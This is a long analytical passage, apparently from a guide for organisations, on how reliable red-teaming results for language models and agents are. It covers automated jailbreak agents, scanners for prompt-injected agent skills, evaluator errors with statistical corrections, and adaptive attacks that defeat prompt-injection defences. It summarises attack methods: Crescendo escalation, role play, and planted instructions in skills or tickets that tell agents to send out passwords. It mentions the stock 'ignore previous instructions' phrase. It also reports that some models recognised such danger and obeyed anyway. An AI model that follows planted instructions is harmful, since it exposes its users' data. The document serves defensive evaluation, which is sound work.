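The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. The agent used three attack methods. In one, Crescendo, the attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. In the other two, an attacker model tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. The agent combined these methods with translation, role play and other changes to the prompts.

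It completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual attempts, in about three hours. Nobody wrote any code for the test. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, but their own table of outcomes gives a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% appears to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Of these findings, 152 have low severity, and the remaining 421 equal the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The reported rate therefore seems to count 152 refusals as successful attacks. For a buyer who wants to know how often the model complied, about 60% is the better figure.

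The rates for the separate attack methods don't match the total either. Dheekonda and colleagues report 96% for one method and 100% for the other two, but they give an overall rate of 85%, and an overall rate can't be lower than every rate it combines. They may have counted a goal as achieved if any version of an attack worked. That would be reasonable if they had said so.

Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the responses, an arrangement that garak's developers advise against. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judge models can overestimate severity. Their platform lets people correct the verdicts, but they don't report how many verdicts anyone checked in this test.

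The title of their paper refers to a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the researchers measured only the three hours, since no human team carried out the same test. They also say a full assessment with more attacks and goals would take days. They did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

Some other evidence suggests that automation helps. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mulla and others analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Two of the Dreadnode paper's three authors also worked on that study. The people who automated their attacks may already have been more skilled, which would make automation look more effective than it is.

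An agent like this could save the retailer programming time, but someone would still have to write the test statements. The Llama Scout test only tried to get forbidden text from a model. The library in Dreadnode's agent also includes attacks on tools and groups of agents, but the case study doesn't show how well they work.

### Scanners that read files

All of these tools send input to a target, but another kind of scanner inspects the files an agent depends on, usually before anyone installs them. The most important of these files are skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. An agent may follow a skill's instructions and run its scripts with access to the user's files and passwords. The retailer's developers might download a skill for fixing bugs without noticing that it contains an instruction to send their passwords elsewhere.

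Some scanners check the files against a list of suspicious patterns, some use a language model to read them, and many do both. Some also check tool servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside services. For example, Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, examines an agent's configuration, tool servers and skills. It does part of the analysis on Snyk's computers, so a company with confidential skills should find out what the scanner sends there.

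*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna et al., 2026) compares four skill scanners. The researchers built one of them, SkillSecurer, which uses a language model to read the whole package, quote the dangerous passage and propose a correction. The other three are NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Cisco's Skill Scanner and the scanner in Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

The researchers tested scanners on two sets of skills containing known attacks. They made 180 by adding nine types of attack to 20 skills, and took the other 165 from Skill-Inject, an existing benchmark. A scanner got credit only if it found the planted attack. This is stricter than counting any warning, because a scanner might flag missing documentation but miss an instruction to steal passwords.

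| Scanner | Generated attacks, no language model | Generated attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 | Skill-Inject, no language model | Skill-Inject, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| SkillSpector | 25–26% | 99.4% | 30–32% | 98.8% |
| Skill Scanner | 2% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 54–94% | – | 47–86% |

Scanners that rely on patterns alone miss most of the attacks. Without a language model, Skill Scanner detected only one package on Skill-Inject, which contained the standard phrase telling a model to ignore previous instructions. MalSkillBench, a benchmark by another team, supports this finding. According to Mecca and colleagues, pattern-based scanners found 21–35% of its attacks on an agent's instructions, while those with a language model found up to 98%.

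The stricter scoring also changed the results. With Claude Sonnet 5, Skill Scanner gave at least one warning about every skill in Skill-Inject but found only about 79% of the planted attacks, so a buyer who looked only at the number of flagged skills would have thought it caught them all.

The comparison gives little reason to prefer SkillSecurer to SkillSpector. SkillSpector missed one of the 180 generated attacks and two of the 165 others, and the researchers made several choices that favoured SkillSecurer, their own tool. They made the 180 attacks from skills that SkillSecurer had already passed as safe. They also chose Claude Sonnet 5 because SkillSecurer did best with it on Skill-Inject, then used Skill-Inject as one of the two tests.

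The results for the other scanners are also estimates, because they rely on another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label whether the warnings referred to the planted attack. People checked 64 of these labels and agreed with 52. Ten of the 12 disagreements concerned AI-Infra-Guard, whose warnings were often too general to match with a particular passage. This generality explains the wide ranges in the table and would also make the warnings harder for a developer to act on.

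#### False alarms and real attacks

SkillSecurer flagged 45 of 130 supposedly harmless skills, or about 35%. Reviewers examined its 87 warnings and confirmed 74 as genuine weaknesses, though none looked deliberate. Mecca and colleagues compare the remaining 15% of warnings with false-positive rates of 42–84% for other scanners on a related benchmark. This comparison is probably unfair to the other scanners, because nobody checked whether their warnings were justified. If the benchmark counts every flagged skill as a false alarm, SkillSecurer's comparable figure is 35%.

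The researchers also scanned 954 popular skills from a public catalogue and flagged 168 of them. Reviewers checked a sample of 100 warnings and confirmed 84. Snyk's scanner had flagged 326 of the same skills, but only 61 remained flagged after the researchers removed two broad warnings about outside content and dependencies. Those warnings may still be useful to a cautious company, since indirect prompt injections reach agents through outside content.

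A warning about a file doesn't show that an attack would work. To find out, Mecca and colleagues chose five of the flagged skills and hid attacks in outside content the skills would read, such as tickets and web pages. They ran each skill with six models and counted an attack as successful only if it had an effect they could verify on the test machine. The attacks succeeded in 13 of the 30 runs, and in 3 after they applied SkillSecurer's corrections. For two of the skills, every model recognised the danger, but some carried out the attack anyway.

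The retailer could scan its coding agent's skills before installing them. Scanning the generated attacks with Claude Sonnet 5 cost about 7 to 17 cents per skill. The retailer would then need to run the agent with a planted bug report and a fake password to see whether the remaining weaknesses matter. It should also repeat the scan after every update. But a skill that fetches instructions from a website could still become dangerous even if the files the scanner read stay the same.

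## Checking whether a tool's verdicts and numbers can be trusted

A company can measure evaluator errors like those Brokman and colleagues found in 2024, and adjust the attack success rate for them, but only if someone reads a sample of the responses.

### The same responses, judged twice

In *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), Erez and colleagues tested how garak's results change when only the evaluator changes. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. This produced about 23,000 responses. Garak's default evaluators, most of them rule-based, judged each response, and then a language model, Grok-4.1, judged it again using one general set of instructions for every category.

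The researchers calculated a disagreement rate for each category:

D = (1/N) Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

N, xᵢ and Σ mean the same as in the attack success rate formula, yᵢ is the target's response, and E₁ and E₂ are the two evaluators. The term after the Σ is 1 if their verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If the evaluators differ on 15 of 100 responses, D is 15%.

The evaluators' disagreement rate, D, was above 5%, the researchers' threshold for an unstable category, in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3%, for a category called Continuation, to 97%, for one called Misleading. Two evaluators that decided by coin toss would disagree about half the time. The paper describes rates above 50% as nearly random, but a rate of 97% suggests that the evaluators used opposite criteria for success.

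Disagreement between two evaluators doesn't show which one is right. Suppose the retailer's chatbot replies, "I can't normally do this, but you'll get your money back." A rule-based evaluator might match "I can't" and record a refusal, while a language model records a false promise. Someone who knows the refund policy has to decide. The evaluators can also agree and be wrong, since both may miss the same politely worded promise, and D would then be zero.

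### Reference labels from another model

To estimate which evaluator was right more often, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. It saw each attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but not the earlier verdicts. Garak's evaluators matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The paper calls these figures accuracy, and they varied widely by category:

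| Attack category | Garak's evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Divergence | 37% | 100% |
| DAN | 66% | 92% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |
| Encoding | 72% | 74% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| Average of all 22 | 72% | 89% |

More than half of the improvement comes from the top three rows. Without them, the averages would be about 81% and 88%. In four categories, including Leak Replay, garak's own evaluators did better, so replacing every evaluator isn't the best policy. Replacing only the evaluators with the most to gain gave 88.6% accuracy and added $1.66 to the cost of a scan, while replacing all of them gave 89.3% and added $5.25. The researchers chose the replacements with the same labels that they used to measure the improvement, so the benefit may be smaller on new responses. A majority vote among three language models (88.1%) was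 slightly less accurate than Grok-4.1 alone.

The reference labels may also be wrong. One person, the paper's first author, labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success. This is good evidence that the labels are broadly reasonable, but 200 responses across 25 categories is only eight per category, too few to decide a close comparison such as Encoding. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 may also share some mistakes, since both are language models applying general instructions, and this would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. The paper doesn't compare Grok-4.1 and garak's evaluators directly with the 200 human labels, which would have tested this.

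The count of 22 unstable categories is slightly uncertain, because the accuracy figures for two of them, Snowball and AV Spam Scanning, imply disagreement below the 5% threshold. In Snowball, garak's evaluators matched the reference labels on 99.0% of responses and Grok-4.1 matched them on 99.3%, so the two can't have disagreed on more than 1.7%. The researchers may have calculated the accuracy and disagreement figures from different responses. The broader finding, that the evaluator matters in most categories, doesn't depend on these two.

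According to the paper's abstract, the choice of evaluator can move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points either way. The margin for each category is the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree. The actual difference between their success rates can be smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If each counts ten responses as successes that the other doesn't, their success rates are the same. The margin can also exceed 33 points. Calculated the same way, it would be 40 points for Topic, where agreement is 60%, and 79 points for garak's own evaluators for MalwareGen.

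### Faults in the rest of the test software

Even a perfect evaluator gives a wrong result if the software around it cuts off or loses responses. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models. The audit found 15 kinds of fault, and a single setting could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

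These benchmarks, which include CyberMetric, test knowledge of security, not resistance to attack. Some of the faults were simple:

- RedSage-Bench stopped collecting a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. Its score rose from 0% to 85.9% after the researchers removed the limit and gave it room to finish.
- SecEval allowed responses of only five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.
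- On one CTI-Bench task, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark ignored the other 998, so the score was 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%.

Rankings also changed when Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Users couldn't have avoided these problems by reading the documentation, which omitted 36 of the 72 settings that affect scores and conflicted with the released software on another 8. The new rankings aren't definitive either, because the researchers had to make debatable choices, such as whether to give partial credit.

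These effects may not be the same size in attack tests. Berriche and colleagues think that faults in length limits, stopping rules, answer extraction and the handling of unreadable answers could occur in other fields, but they didn't test this. In an attack test, a length limit could cut off a response after its opening disclaimer and before the harmful instructions, so that the evaluator judges it safe. If the target's service returns an error, a tool might record a failed attack even though the target didn't resist anything. AdvBench's rule would count the same error message as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

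The retailer should therefore count empty, truncated and error responses before looking at the success rate, and repeat those attempts after fixing the cause. It can also run a few attacks on a deliberately unprotected copy of the chatbot. If none succeeds, the test is probably faulty. Berriche and colleagues recommend saving the raw responses so that a team can change the evaluator later and judge the same responses again without repeating the attacks.

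### Labelling a sample by hand

Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 attempts to get a false promise from its public chatbot, and the evaluator flags 200 of them as successful. The team checks a random sample of 100 flagged responses for false alarms, and another 100 from the 800 unflagged responses for successful attacks that the evaluator missed.

Labelling only the responses that a judge model flags can show how many of its flags are wrong, but not how many harmful responses it missed. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 jailbreak responses that a judge model had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, so the percentages seem to be swapped.) The researchers didn't label unflagged responses, because most were plain refusals, so they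 couldn't estimate how many successful attacks the judge had missed.

They also found that four other judge models did little better than chance on these responses. This is partly because one judge had already accepted every response in the set, rightly or wrongly, and the set contained none of the obvious refusals that an evaluator would normally get right.

Other hand checks have given better results. In *SynChain* (2026), people reviewed 100 records of agents under attack and agreed with the judge model on 96. All four errors were false alarms. The paper reports no evidence of a systematic bias (p = 0.125), but that is the lowest value its statistical test could have given with only four disagreements.

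*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement between human labels and its main judge, Llama Guard 3, on 97 responses. Llama Guard's five errors were all false alarms, but another judge, ShieldGemma, missed ten responses that people counted as compliant. A company therefore can't assume its own evaluator errs in the same direction as somebody else's.

Two people should label each response separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdict or each other's labels. They need a written rule, which the test statement should supply. Their percentage of agreement can look impressive even if the rule is poor, because most attacks fail. If each person marked 10% of responses as successful at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

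kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labellers agreed on 90% of responses, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A result this low often means the rule is unclear. For example, one labeller may have counted "you should be able to get a refund" as a promise while the other did not. The team should clarify the rule and label the responses again. The manager in charge of refunds can settle any remaining disputes.

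Suppose the labellers conclude that 80 of the 100 flagged responses were real successes, as were 5 of the 100 unflagged ones. The team has to scale these results up to the full run before calculating error rates. Each flagged response in the sample represents two in the run, and each unflagged one represents eight:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack really succeeded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
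| Attack really failed | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Sensitivity, the share of successful attacks that the evaluator flags, is 160/200, or 0.80. Specificity, the share of failed attacks that it doesn't flag, is 760/800, or 0.95. A team that calculated these from the sample without scaling it to the full run would get 0.94 for sensitivity and 0.83 for specificity, because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the run.

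The evaluator's reported success rate of 20% happens to be right here, since 40 false alarms cancel out 40 missed successes.

### Correcting the success rate

The retailer now rewrites the chatbot's instructions and repeats the 1,000 attempts, and the evaluator flags 12%. This observed rate contains the real successes that the evaluator caught and the failed attacks that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

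Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the retailer's figures, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%, so about 93 attacks succeeded. The evaluator caught about 75 of them and missed 19, but it also flagged 45 attacks that had failed. The new instructions more than halved the success rate, from 20% to 9.3%, although the evaluator's figures showed a fall only to 12%.

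Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge responses, and shows that an imperfect evaluator overstates low rates and understates high ones. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 overstates attack success rates below 20% and understates those above it. Below 20%, there are so many failed attacks that the 5% wrongly counted as successes outnumber the successes the evaluator misses.

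The corrected rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 13%, allowing for chance in both the 1,000 attempts and the 200 labels and assuming the attempts are independent. More labels would narrow the interval. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels, the retailer would label almost four failures for every success, because false alarms contribute so much to the error when the rate is low.

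Correcting a judge model's estimate isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, estimating the rate from the labels alone was more precise than correcting the estimate from any of the judges. If a test produces only two or three hundred responses, the retailer might as well have people read them all.

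#### When the correction fails

A weak evaluator needs replacing because the correction can't reliably compensate for its errors. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the evaluator flags successful and failed attacks at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, a small error in either figure or in the observed rate causes a large error in the result. For example, with a sum of 1.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

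The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the retailer's evaluator had flagged 3% of attempts, the corrected rate would be −2.7%. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of attempts even if every attack fails, so the 3% could all be false alarms. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero. The retailer should still report an upper limit, since zero is only the best estimate.

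Less obviously, correcting a judge model's verdicts can make a comparison less accurate if the error rates come from a different target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts made Gemma look about 13 points worse than Qwen. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

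The retailer took the same risk when it applied error rates from the old chatbot to the new one. The correction still works if the attack success rate changes. But if the new instructions make the chatbot refuse in different words, the evaluator may produce more false alarms. The team should label another sample, from the new version, and recalculate the error rates. It also needs separate error rates for different kinds of attack, since an evaluator that detects false promises in a chat may be poor at judging responses to encoded text.

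Vendors can run into all of these problems too. Fiedler recommends that reports state whether the results are corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether those labels came from the model under test, and what the sensitivity and specificity are, with confidence intervals. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same information.

### What a run without successes shows

Suppose the retailer tests its coding agent 300 times with planted bug reports, and the fake password never leaves the test machine. The attack could still succeed about 1% of the time. If its true success rate were exactly 1%, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

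In general, the upper limit after n independent attempts without a success is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limits in the table hold only if the evaluator catches every success. If it catches only 80% of successes, the limit after 300 attempts rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

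Small tests are just as uncertain when some attacks succeed. In the earlier example of the support agent, the planted instructions worked in four of eight tickets. That is a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 84%. The result proves that the attack can work, which may be all the retailer needs to know before fixing the agent, but eight tickets are too few to estimate precisely how often it works.

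The attempts also have to be independent, and in scans they often aren't. If the 300 attempts are 30 bug reports sent ten times each, and the agent always reacts the same way to a given report, the retailer has in effect made only 30 attempts, and the upper limit is about 10%. Erez and colleagues' 23,000 responses include such repetition, because the team scanned each model three times with its randomness set to zero.

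A team can use a cluster bootstrap to account for attempts on the same bug report being related. The team draws bug reports at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original test. It keeps all ten attempts for each report drawn, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times because comments on the same paper are related. The method doesn't give a useful interval when no attempts succeed, because every resample also has a success rate of zero.

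### Success over repeated attempts

Real attackers can often try again. If an attack has a 2% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636

A report could describe the same agent as 2% or about 64% vulnerable, depending on how many tries the test allowed, so a buyer who compares two success rates has to check the number of tries behind each.

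The 64% figure is often wrong for a real system because it assumes that every attack has the same chance of success. Suppose that 2% of attack prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The average for a single attempt is still 2%, but repeating the same prompt 50 times doesn't raise it. If half of the prompts have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average after 50 tries is about 43%. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the chance of success differed between requests. Changing the model's randomness setting greatly changed the spread of these chances, but the average success rate for a single attempt mostly stayed about the same.

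Attempts can also affect each other in other ways, which may help either the attacker or the retailer. An attacker who learns from each failure may have more than a 64% chance of success. Locking an account after five suspicious messages would keep many attackers from reaching 50 attempts. The retailer can avoid assuming independence by testing complete series of 50 attempts, with the account limits switched on, and counting the series in which at least one attempt succeeds.

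False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks as successful. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The retailer could test an agent that resists every attack and get a report that about 92% of the 50-attempt series succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises the same concern about an attack called Best-of-N, which makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In tests of this kind, someone should read the response behind each reported success before counting it.

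## Whether a good score predicts resistance to a real attacker

Even an accurate attack success rate only describes the attacks in the test. Many researchers argue that a low rate is poor evidence of resistance to real attackers. Published attacks don't change, so a developer can adjust a defence until it stops them, whereas a real attacker can see that one attack has failed and write another. Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then resist them without getting better at resisting new ones. Studies strongly support the claim that attackers can adapt to defences, but the evidence on leakage is mostly indirect.

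### The same defences under static and adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers that learn from the target's responses, and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. The table gives their results for 11 defences. They also got past the twelfth, Data Sentinel, but measured it differently.

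| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
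| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. Researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, and an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so evaluator errors don't explain the difference between these results and the static ones.

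The study shows that these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail in real use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Some attackers also had information that an outsider might lack, such as a detector's confidence score. The benchmarks also differed, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

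Later studies found the same problem with weaker attackers. The attacker in AutoDojo is told only whether each attack succeeded, not which defence it faces. It got 28% of its attacks past PIGuard, the detector mentioned earlier. Five of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested almost completely stopped the static attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo got past four of those five. The fifth, Progent, limits the tool calls an agent can make, so it doesn't have to recognise malicious text.

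*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller difference than Nasr and colleagues did, even though the researchers were presenting their own defence and so had a reason to make existing ones look weak. They compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. The gap depends on the attacker and the target, so a buyer can't estimate an adaptive result by adding a standard margin to a static one.

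An adaptive test can also be too weak to reveal much. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, describes trying an automated attacker that improves by learning which attempts work, but the attacker received no useful feedback to learn from. The paper leaves those runs out of its results because a failed search for attacks isn't evidence that a defence is robust. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that Siren, the attacker in the AgentDojo test described earlier, rarely succeeded even against older models. Before relying on a vendor's "adaptive" result, a buyer should ask whether the same attacker has ever succeeded against a comparable system.

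### Public competitions

Competitions let many people attack the same models and adapt as they go. Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts them, ran one in March and April 2025 with 22 models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to break its rules in every way the competition tested.

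Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The paper reports an overall rate of 12.7%, which it calculates by dividing successes by user sessions. One session can contain several attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower, at about 3% (60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

A second competition, in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in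 all 37.

Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so these rates don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call them an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The study did not cover attacks spread over several turns.

By autumn 2026, the attacks from this competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The researchers then built a new test with 100 scenarios and an attacker made up of many AI agents that share notes. This attacker still got the models to obey planted instructions, and it did better when it ran on more capable models. An old score can therefore become too optimistic even if the target hasn't changed, because attackers can switch to a better model.

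The planted instructions in this test were deliberately harmless. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session was instructed to record someone's health data. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys text it should ignore, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that fails might still refuse to send a password to a stranger.

### What OpenAI's GPT-Red shows

Some developers now build their own adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026) announced a model trained to attack other models. The training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the models it attacked for resisting them and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

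OpenAI reran the scenarios from the late-2025 competition against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human attackers in 13%. The earlier finding that people did better than automated search came from different attackers, targets and tests, so the two results may not contradict each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

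OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much a score depends on the attacks:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Saved human attacks from the competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in settings kept out of training | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the competition's scenarios | Just under 4% |
| Especially strong attacks, and types of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

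The 0% and just under 4% rates come from the same scenarios, so a buyer who saw only the results on the saved attacks would have thought the problem was solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, many attacks get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so an equally capable attacker with an unfamiliar style might do better. But OpenAI ran the competition scenarios without the protections it uses around the model in its products. Wallace and colleagues also say that labelling errors and ambiguous cases can keep a model from a perfect score, so some of the failures in the last row may not be real.

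Outsiders can't repeat the most important tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. That is a reasonable precaution with a model trained to attack, but it means readers have to trust OpenAI for the figures in the table. The Decoder repeats the figures without testing them. Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own tools, and the competition's organisers offer to run their full set of saved attacks on request, which could confirm the 0%. Even then, a buyer couldn't compare GPT-5.6's score against GPT-Red with a competitor's score against a different private attacker.

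### Whether test cases leak into training

Developers train models on known attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe this as common practice, and warn that models quickly learn the particular patterns in the training data but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. After the late-2025 competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models. Training on these attacks can make a model safer, but it also makes the attacks less useful for predicting how the model will respond to new ones.

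It is harder to show how much leakage has improved any particular score. Adaptive attacks would probably do better than static ones even if a model had never seen the test cases, so the gap between the two doesn't measure leakage. A clean experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on the test cases. None of the studies above did this. OpenAI describes the competition attacks in its GPT-5.6 test as held out, meaning it didn't train on them, but outsiders can't check this.

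The organisers of both competitions have taken precautions. They planned a private leaderboard for the attacks from the first competition, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to those attacks. They published only 95 attacks from the second, none of which had worked on a model with private parameters.

The retailer could write its own attacks, keep them private and compare their success rate with that of published attacks of the same kind. If only the new ones work, the published attacks may have leaked into the model's training data, or the new ones may be stronger. Either way, the retailer shouldn't rely on the published score. It should also check whether its supplier can train on the test conversations, because if so, the new attacks may not stay private.

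### What static tests are good for

A static test is easy to repeat and runs the same attacks against every target, so it is good at catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back. The retailer can save every attack that has worked on its support agent and rerun them after each change. If an attack that had stopped working succeeds again, the team knows which case to investigate. Adaptive tests are less suitable for this because their attacks change from one run to the next.

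A failure is also more informative than a pass. It shows that anyone could exploit the agent by copying a published attack, while an agent that passes may still be vulnerable to a small variation. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful because they stop some unsophisticated attackers, and a static test can check for that protection. The team should send each attack more than once, since some attacks that had succeeded in the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

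Static attacks can also help compare models if the attacks are recent and strong. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The Claude models remained the most resistant, as they had been in the live competition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A collection of attacks that beat only weak models would therefore be a poor test of a strong one.

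### Why a model's score doesn't carry over to an application

The same model can be more vulnerable in one product than in another, because the application determines what text reaches the model and what the model can do. In the late-2025 competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots. The retailer's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) may also make an attack easier or harder. The document-search assistant is also exposed through the data it retrieves, since its index includes emails from outsiders.

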